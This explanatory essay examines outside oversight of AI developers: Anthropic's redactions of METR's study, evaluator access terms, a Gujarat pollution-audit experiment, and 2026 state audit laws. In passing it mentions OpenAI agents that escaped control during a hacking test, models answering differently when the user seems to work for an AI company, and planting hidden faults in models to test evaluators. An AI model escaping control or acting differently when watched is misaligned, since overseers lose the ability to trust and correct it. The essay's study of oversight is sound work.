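Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages. It could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the gaps were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

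As a result, METR wrote, the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers know, for example, that METR puts AI's share of the acceleration at about 80 per cent, but they cannot see most of the reasoning. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A second group of experts with the same documents might therefore have reached a different figure.

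The missing pages are unlikely to contain something much worse than METR's conclusions, because METR had read the redacted evidence and took it into account. It would therefore be too harsh to follow Milgrom's argument here and treat whatever the company withheld as bad news. But the redactions do prevent readers from catching METR's own mistakes, since nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the October assessment against the original evidence. When the Hugging Face investigators used an AI model to analyse transcripts, they caught several of its errors because they could go back to the originals.

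METR does have some things in its favour as a source. It is funded by donations, and its staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. It also reported reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The test scores concentrate on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. Either could make the acceleration look too large. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index had at times understated how much more useful models had become in practice.

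METR's earlier work also shows that redactions on this scale are not routine. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted. That report was about whether agents could escape their developers' control. A study of why research has become faster is bound to come closer to a company's trade secrets, because the evidence about the danger is largely the same as the evidence about how to build better models.

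### Were the redactions justified?

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that worried METR. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but said he thought the company had made the right decision.

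The second reason is a good one for cutting some of the material. If Anthropic has found a way of organising research that doubles its speed, a public description could help every competitor do the same. Someone who cared only about safety might cut that description too.

The redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, according to KSL. Keeping information from competitors is a less convincing reason to redact estimates of how large the acceleration is, because a competitor cannot copy a number. A breakdown by area of research might show a competitor where to look, but Anthropic could have removed the names of the areas and left the range of estimates.

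The commercial reason is more awkward, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could have been the largest such sale ever. Both reasons would lead the company to remove much the same pages, so readers cannot tell which one was decisive. Showing the complete report in confidence to a government body would help to settle this. The fear of helping other developers would be a weaker objection, because a government is not a competitor. thezvi makes a similar suggestion, which he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. Officials might leak the report, and they have no obvious duty to keep it secret for ever, but showing it to a handful of them would be less risky than publishing it.

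The timing also raises the possibility that Anthropic allowed the headline because it was good for business. Investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before. The finding is therefore not a pure admission against interest, and Anthropic's decision to let METR publish it is weak evidence of the company's candour. METR's finding that the August report understated the acceleration is stronger evidence, because Anthropic allowed it to be published when a company that wanted to control its image could have been expected to resist.

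### A veto that nobody used

Two weeks earlier METR had published a much lighter review, under stricter terms, of the August report's chapter on misalignment, which means an AI model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or stop its publication. They worked only from the company's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic made no redactions. It suggested minor changes, some of which the reviewers accepted, but these did not alter any conclusion.

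Anthropic had more power over the October review than over the November one, but it redacted nothing in October and cut the November review heavily. This is probably because METR saw only a report in October and so had few secrets to reveal. METR learned far more from the evidence behind the November review, although the October one may look more open.

A company that can veto criticism can distort the public record without changing any review the public sees. Suppose an evaluator approves 90 per cent of sound safety arguments and 40 per cent of unsound ones. A published approval has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 with or without a veto, because the company would have published the approval anyway. But suppose the company privately hires three such evaluators, who judge independently, and publishes one approval if it gets any. It will then have an approval to publish for 99.9 per cent of sound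 arguments and 78.4 per cent of unsound ones, so the ratio falls to 1.27, not much better than the company's own word in the earlier example.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but the calculation shows why outsiders should want developers to announce each review when it begins, so that anyone can tell if a report is missing.

### Anthropic's new terms

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Jurkovic and colleagues had started work before this change, and McCandlish says the acceleration study was also separate from the new arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers, shown here with the two earlier reviews.

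| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Can Anthropic block publication? | What Anthropic can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Yes | Any part |
| Acceleration study, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | METR could share its broadest conclusions | Any non-public information |
| First tier | Material for a narrow investigation | Yes, it has to approve the report | Covered by the approval |
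| Second tier | More information | No | Some material, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third tier | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | No | Narrowly defined material, and the evaluator can object publicly |

Only METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have offices, company computers and access to internal systems. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

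The third tier removes the veto and most of the delay. METR's staff can watch a model being trained and need not wait for a report on it, but customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models are off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that designs could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share them when there is a strong enough reason. This restriction could matter if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, which a risk assessor would want to know early. METR also keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

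The new terms might not have stopped Anthropic from cutting the evidence it removed in November. The company says it will require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, but in the same announcement it gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information that it cannot share publicly. If those are among the categories, Anthropic could remove much the same evidence about acceleration again. METR could then protest in public, but readers would still not see the evidence.

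Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose its regulator or ask the examiners to leave. Anthropic picked METR, and it pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself considers this arrangement inferior to pooled or government funding. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

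### The argument over who controls publication

The announcement followed weeks of negotiation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, whose story The Indian Express ran as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of the talks by 8 October.

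Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they had learned how its models work. Anthropic's three tiers fit that description. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major cuts.

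These replies do not refute Reuters' sources. A company can control which facts a report may contain without approving its text, as OpenAI did with the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. But the sources were anonymous and described unfinished talks, and Anthropic's published terms are better than those it was reportedly seeking ten days earlier.

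The companies also worried, understandably, that evaluators who work inside several developers could carry secrets from one to another. The remedies under discussion included barring evaluators from working for two developers at once and having company employees watch them. Barring them would make it harder for evaluators to compare companies. Having employees watch might hinder them more, because an employee is less likely to describe a problem in front of a colleague. Some of Boeing's representatives had similar worries about speaking up.

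METR published its own proposed conditions on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists three of them: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had already signed a separate letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

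The acceleration study was timely and open. METR published it a week after the work ended and stated its limits at the top. But a report can meet all three of METR's conditions and still omit most of the evidence, because disclosing redactions does not limit how much is redacted. A stronger condition would require the company to show whatever it removed to another qualified reader whom it did not choose.

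OpenAI's programme for outside assessors, announced in November, gives four organisations narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. Critics contrasted it with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI had said in September that developers and assessors should agree on the scope and access before testing begins, and that assessors should control their findings while developers protect sensitive information. That arrangement is reasonable for testing a particular model but a poor substitute for an employee's access, because an assessor who has to name the subject in advance can't pursue unexpected findings.

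## An experiment in Gujarat on who chooses and pays auditors

AI developers choose, and sometimes pay, the outsiders who evaluate them. How much this distorts the findings is hard to measure, because nobody knows what a perfectly honest and competent evaluator would have reported. Distortion is easier to measure in pollution audits, because someone else can measure the pollution again. Economists did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors, outside parties who check a company's compliance with a stated standard. When the factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors, and other engineers re-measured some of the results, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent.

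### Audits that cost less than the work

A 1996 ruling by Gujarat's High Court required heavily polluting plants to send the state's pollution regulator an audit every year. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure pollutants in its waste water and smoke. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

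Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. A plant that only wanted a favourable report had no reason to pay for real measurements. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the economists that the system produced unreliable information.

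### Two sets of rules for the same auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator from 2009. It covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

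Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this type, made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the colleges' earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

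Towards the end, the colleges also re-measured a sample of the plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulates, an air pollutant that damages the lungs and heart, the auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were making up readings slightly below the limit to save money on measuring.

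The table covers all the pollutants and is calculated from the study's regression results.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plant chooses and pays | Auditor assigned and re-checked |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to re-measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

The difference shrank by 81 per cent. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were, so a plant could have made an honest auditor look dishonest by running its filters only for the audit. This probably does not explain the original difference, because plants under the new rules also knew the audit dates, and their auditors' readings nearly matched the colleges'.

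In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Within the same firm, the share of readings that auditors reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower under the new rules, so the new rules did not just attract more honest auditors.

These figures also imply that a favourable audit was stronger evidence under the new rules. Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one, they passed about 65 per cent of violations under the old rules and 14 per cent under the new ones. A pass therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 under the old rules and 7 under the new. For someone who starts out 80 per cent sure that a plant is within the limit, a pass raises belief to 86 per cent under the old rules and 97 per cent under the new, so only the new audit would meet a 90 per cent standard of proof.

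### Cleaner plants, up to a point

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The improvement was mainly in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, puts the overall fall at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

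A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this result. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had bad records and their other samples were also dirty. The share of readings within the limit also rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

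Mainly the dirtiest plants improved, probably because honest audits put the others at little risk of severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened the plant with closure or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

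### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant under the new rules got a randomly assigned auditor, fixed fees and re-measurement together, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. With only 473 plants, testing each change separately would not have produced useful estimates.

They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If auditors earn more but nobody checks them, they can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If plants still choose their auditors, the risk of being caught by re-measurement has to outweigh the business an auditor gains by being lenient. If a randomly assigned auditor's fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, the auditor will still be tempted not to measure.

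The timing gives some evidence that pay affected what auditors reported. When accuracy began to affect their pay at the start of the second year, the pollution they reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. There was no such jump under the old rules. But every auditor working under the new rules got the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed.

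### The part that Gujarat left out

Uncertainty about which parts of the reform worked became important when the state adopted only some of them. The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, which delayed it until January 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator then assigned auditors at random and fixed their fees, but four years later it had not introduced on-site re-measurement. Officials read the auditors' reports instead. A former official said that the regulator had adopted only the few practical suggestions and kept the rest for later.

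An official cannot tell from a report whether its numbers were measured or invented. Auditors who are assigned at random can't expect to be rehired for being lenient, but they can still save money by skipping the site visit, or take a bribe. Gujarat therefore lacked the part of the reform most likely to detect false reports.

A reader of the publicity might not have realised this. J-PAL announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that auditors would have their work "double-checked for accuracy". It later wrote that the regulator had expanded the tested reforms across the state, but did not mention the missing re-measurement. 3ie, which funded the study, also had an interest in describing it as a success, so its report that an important part was missing is particularly believable.

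India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined the scheme in 2022. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a report on air pollution in Gujarat, covers audit reports for 2017 to 2019 from 26 industrial units, including power stations and refineries. Air readings in the audits did not match those from the regulator's inspections or from continuous monitors. The public could not see the audit reports. CAG concluded that the "very purpose" of the scheme was defeated.

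That harsh verdict rests partly on the absence of figures for total emissions, and the state government fairly replied that the legal limits apply to concentrations, not totals. CAG also did not give the size or direction of the mismatches. Its 26 units came from eight industries, whereas most plants in the experiment were textile factories. Its findings are a reason to worry about the audits, but we cannot tell from them whether false reports had become as common as before.

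Re-measurement also needs staff, and the regulator was losing them. The state abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018, although the number of permits it had issued more than tripled between 2008 and 2020. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the reform and did not adopt it. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 provide for random assignment of auditors, but Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* warns that the rules' success will depend partly on the auditors' capacity and independence.

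### Sponsored trials that pass inspection

Medicine has a similar problem, because drug companies pay for many of the studies of their own products. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues examined this problem in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies of such products.

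Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95 per cent interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 per cent of other studies reached each of these results, about 76 per cent of sponsored studies would report that the product worked and about 80 per cent would reach a favourable conclusion. Only four papers provided evidence on harmful side effects, and it was too uncertain to show a difference.

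The usual measures of study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients to treatments at random and following them up, and better at concealing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often.

A study can score well on method even when the choice of question was biased. A company could, for example, compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's and then run the trial impeccably. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

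The better results of sponsored studies may also have an innocent explanation, which is that companies pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising. The review cannot rule this out because it compared existing studies and could not assign sponsors at random. But promising drugs would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less well.

The medical evidence adds to the experiment in Gujarat because AI evaluators, like medical researchers, have to decide what to test. A developer that influences this choice can get a favourable report without the evaluator falsifying any results. For example, it could ask the evaluator to test whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests in English when the weakness is in other languages.

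### Who can dismiss an AI evaluator

Developers mostly choose which outsiders see inside their companies, and Anthropic also pays one of them, Accenture. Common Sense Media is an exception, because anyone can open a ChatGPT account and test the chatbot.

Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but it cannot continue its work there without the company's permission. The unpaid investigators of the Hugging Face attack worried about losing future invitations. Gujarat's auditors had a similar reason to please the plants, which might rehire them.

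METR's supporters could reply that its reputation matters more to it than any single invitation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better where a few well-known auditors dominate a market. But they note that American credit-rating agencies, which are few and famous, did not reliably produce good ratings. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

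A closer copy of the Gujarat reform would have every frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) pay into a common fund. An outside body would hire evaluators with this money, assign them to developers and set their fees. A developer could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest but could not replace one for being too critical. Anthropic considers pooled funding better than paying an evaluator directly.

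*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, also discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay, and the alternatives. Pooling the money would not be enough if developers still chose the evaluators, because a developer could spend its share of the fund on a friendly one, much as factories in Gujarat looked for lenient auditors.

### Too few people to draw from

Random assignment was easy in Gujarat because more auditors applied than the experiment needed, and they could all do roughly the same job. AI evaluators are more specialised, so a random draw might assign experts on deceptive behaviour to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

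In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Few organisations could supply such a team.

Instead of assigning evaluators purely by lottery, an outside body could pick the best-qualified one or draw at random from those who know the subject. Either method should keep the Gujarat rule that the company does not choose its own evaluator.

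Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. METR's view of Anthropic's research kept changing as it learned more, so a team that was replaced every few months might never understand enough to find a problem. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for more than a year.

Longer assignments can bring evaluators too close to the company. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, calls giving evaluators desks beside a company's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also worries that evaluators may come to see the staff as friends, but he says that they primarily need access to people. Evaluators who talk to the staff every day will almost certainly get to know them. A fixed term that the company cannot shorten would at least stop it from dismissing a critical evaluator,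 and a different team could re-check the work.

AI evaluations would have to be re-checked much more often than audits were in Gujarat. A team there could audit 15 plants a year. If it cheated at every one and each audit had a 20 per cent chance of being re-checked, it would escape detection in about 3.5 per cent of years. At the same rate of re-checking, an AI evaluator that produced two dishonest reviews a year would escape detection in 64 per cent of years. To catch the evaluator as reliably, someone would have to re-check about four reviews in five. That would occupy many of the few qualified people, though a re-check could repeat just selected parts of a review.

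### Re-checking without a legal limit

The colleges in Gujarat could catch a false reading because they used the same methods as the auditors and the law set a numerical limit for particulates, 150 milligrams per cubic metre. AI safety mostly has no such limits, and Krywko writes that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

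Two honest and competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users, just as the pathologists who re-read the Dow liver slides disagreed about tumours they could all see under a microscope. Paying AI evaluators for accuracy, as Gujarat paid its auditors, could then reward them for agreeing with whoever re-checks their work, and the first evaluator to notice a new danger might lose money.

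This is a good reason not to copy the bonus scheme, but many parts of an AI evaluation can still be checked. A second team can count how often a chatbot names a crisis hotline, repeat a test of whether a model follows forbidden instructions, or read the transcripts to check whether the evaluator described them fairly. These checks would not show how dangerous the model is, but they would expose an evaluator who invented results or skipped the work, as many auditors in Gujarat did.

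For harder judgements, an outside body could test evaluators on cases where the body already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. Researchers could train a model to have a hidden fault and include it among the ordinary models they give an evaluator. An evaluator that repeatedly missed such faults would deserve less trust when it reported no faults in other models. The method can test only for faults that somebody has thought of planting.

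Re-checks must also account for models behaving differently with different people. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. A second evaluator who presented himself the same way as the first might therefore repeat the first one's mistake. The colleges in Gujarat had the advantage of arriving unannounced, and Chiodo similarly recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that a random sample of ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen.

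### Grading the checks

Because checks vary so much in depth, readers need to know what kind of check lies behind a favourable report. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes graded "AI Assurance Levels" to show this. Accountants already make a similar distinction between a review of a company's accounts, which offers only limited assurance because they mainly ask questions and look for anything odd, and a full audit, which offers more because they also test the records.

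METR's work at Anthropic shows why such grades would help. In October it reviewed one internal document, and in November it studied company data. Newspapers could accurately call both "independent reviews", though the second could detect many errors that the first could not.

A grade should also depend on who chose the evaluator, who paid, and whether anyone repeated the measurements. A grade based only on the auditors' qualifications and the three visits they were supposed to make would have made Gujarat's old audits look thorough. A high grade could even do harm if it reassured people who would otherwise have checked for themselves.

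## Voluntary pledges and the audit laws of 2026

Until 2026, American AI developers could largely decide whether outsiders checked their safety work. The main limits on them were promises they had written themselves or made to the White House. Three states have now passed laws that punish false statements about catastrophic risks from AI. Illinois will also require a yearly audit from 2028, but the developer will still choose and pay the auditor.

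### What became of the 2023 promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, and report what the models could and could not safely do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for evidence in documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest with their colleagues.

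The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent. Apple came last with four points, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. The worst results were for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was about 17 per cent. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it reports imply 17.)

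A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had not promised to publish any, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a detailed account of their security might help a thief. How far a zero should lower belief that a company kept a promise depends on how often companies that keep one publish evidence. Suppose an outsider is 80 per cent sure that a company protects its weights, and only a fifth of companies that do so would publish evidence. Finding none should lower the outsider's belief only slightly, to 76 per cent.

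Rewards for reporting flaws are different, because they hardly work unless outsiders know about them. If nine in ten companies that offer such rewards announce them, someone who was 80 per cent confident that a company offered them should be only 29 per cent confident after finding no announcement. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment.

A high score is not proof of safety either. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for any reasonable step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although its encryption makes child abuse on its platforms harder to detect. OpenAI's top score did not mean it could contain its agents in July 2026. The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what the companies did, since they might have done the same without promising.

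### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's safety policy was more specific than the White House commitments. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

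Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe (Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. AI developers' safety commitments still have some value, although some people have concluded that they have none. Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons when it could have kept the pledge on paper and ignored it. The new policy also provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. METR reviewed one such report and found that it understated how fast AI was accelerating research.

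But the critics are right about the pause itself. Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that it would have competitors, and a pledge to pause was useful only if it held when pausing would hurt the company. A promise to pause unless competitors keep going does not commit a company to much.

Whether a pause would make the world less safe depends on whether a less careful developer would take the lead. That is plausible for a pause of a year, but less so for one of a few weeks. OpenAI delayed training its most advanced models in 2026 and is still one of the leading developers. Every developer can also make Anthropic's argument about the others, so if the argument is correct, it is a reason for rules that bind them all. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

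Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May, according to its published version history. Anyone relying on a company's safety policy should therefore check which version is in force.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator will make a separate assessment. A committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

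Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The four commitments include no deadline, penalty or duty to publish the auditor's findings. A company could keep them by hiring a lenient evaluator for a week, without publishing a report.

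The accord is more precise than some of the 2023 commitments, since outsiders can at least check whether a company has set up a board committee. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the accord should give people more confidence in the technology. But six of the leading American developers signed it, so a signature does not help anyone tell a careful developer from a careless one.

The accord could still have some legal force. If a company falsely told customers that independent auditors checked its safeguards, a state could sue it for deception, as several states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

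### What developers must now disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of the three state laws. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, both take effect in January 2027. Lawyers disagree about how consistent the laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard.

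| Law | Must the developer have an outside audit? | Who chooses and pays the checker? | Highest fine for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Nobody has to | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Nobody has to | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union, AI Act | No, but the regulator can test models | The regulator | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

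All three state laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. California generally allows 15 days for these reports, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

These duties cover only some of the harms that worry the public. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The definition excludes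 cases in which a chatbot fails suicidal teenagers one at a time, regardless of the total number.

The Hugging Face attack might not have counted as a reportable incident in Illinois either. As far as anyone knows, it injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law also exempts tests designed to produce such behaviour. The agents escaped during a test of hacking, so lawyers could argue about whether the exemption applied.

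The public may not hear of an incident even when a developer reports it. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, according to the California Legislature. Illinois does the same, and will publish only anonymised and combined information in a yearly report starting in 2029.

The EU's AI Act relies more on what developers tell the regulator. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documents that the European Commission can demand.

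### Who chooses the auditor

SB 315 goes beyond the laws of California and New York by requiring developers with revenue above $500 million a year to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the result can still affect whether the auditor is rehired, because the developer is free to choose a different one the next year. Factories in Gujarat were also free to choose their auditors, who falsely reported many pollution readings as clean.

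The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on the premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it with any permitted redactions, and describe and justify those redactions as far as secrecy allows.

State officials have a right only to the redacted report. If they obtain a full copy, the law exempts it from public-records requests, but it does not require the developer to provide one. If a company removed most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did from METR's study, officials might have to go to court to see it.

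The auditor decides only whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, which largely means whether it has followed its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass honestly. The same section prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor should also compare the company's public statements with its internal documents. This comparison may be the most useful part of the audit, though a busy auditor could easily treat it as a formality.

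California does not require audits of frontier developers. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors, CIO Dive reports. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company may pay its assessor at market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from the audited system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive. This gives developers a reason to buy an audit and to look for a lenient one.

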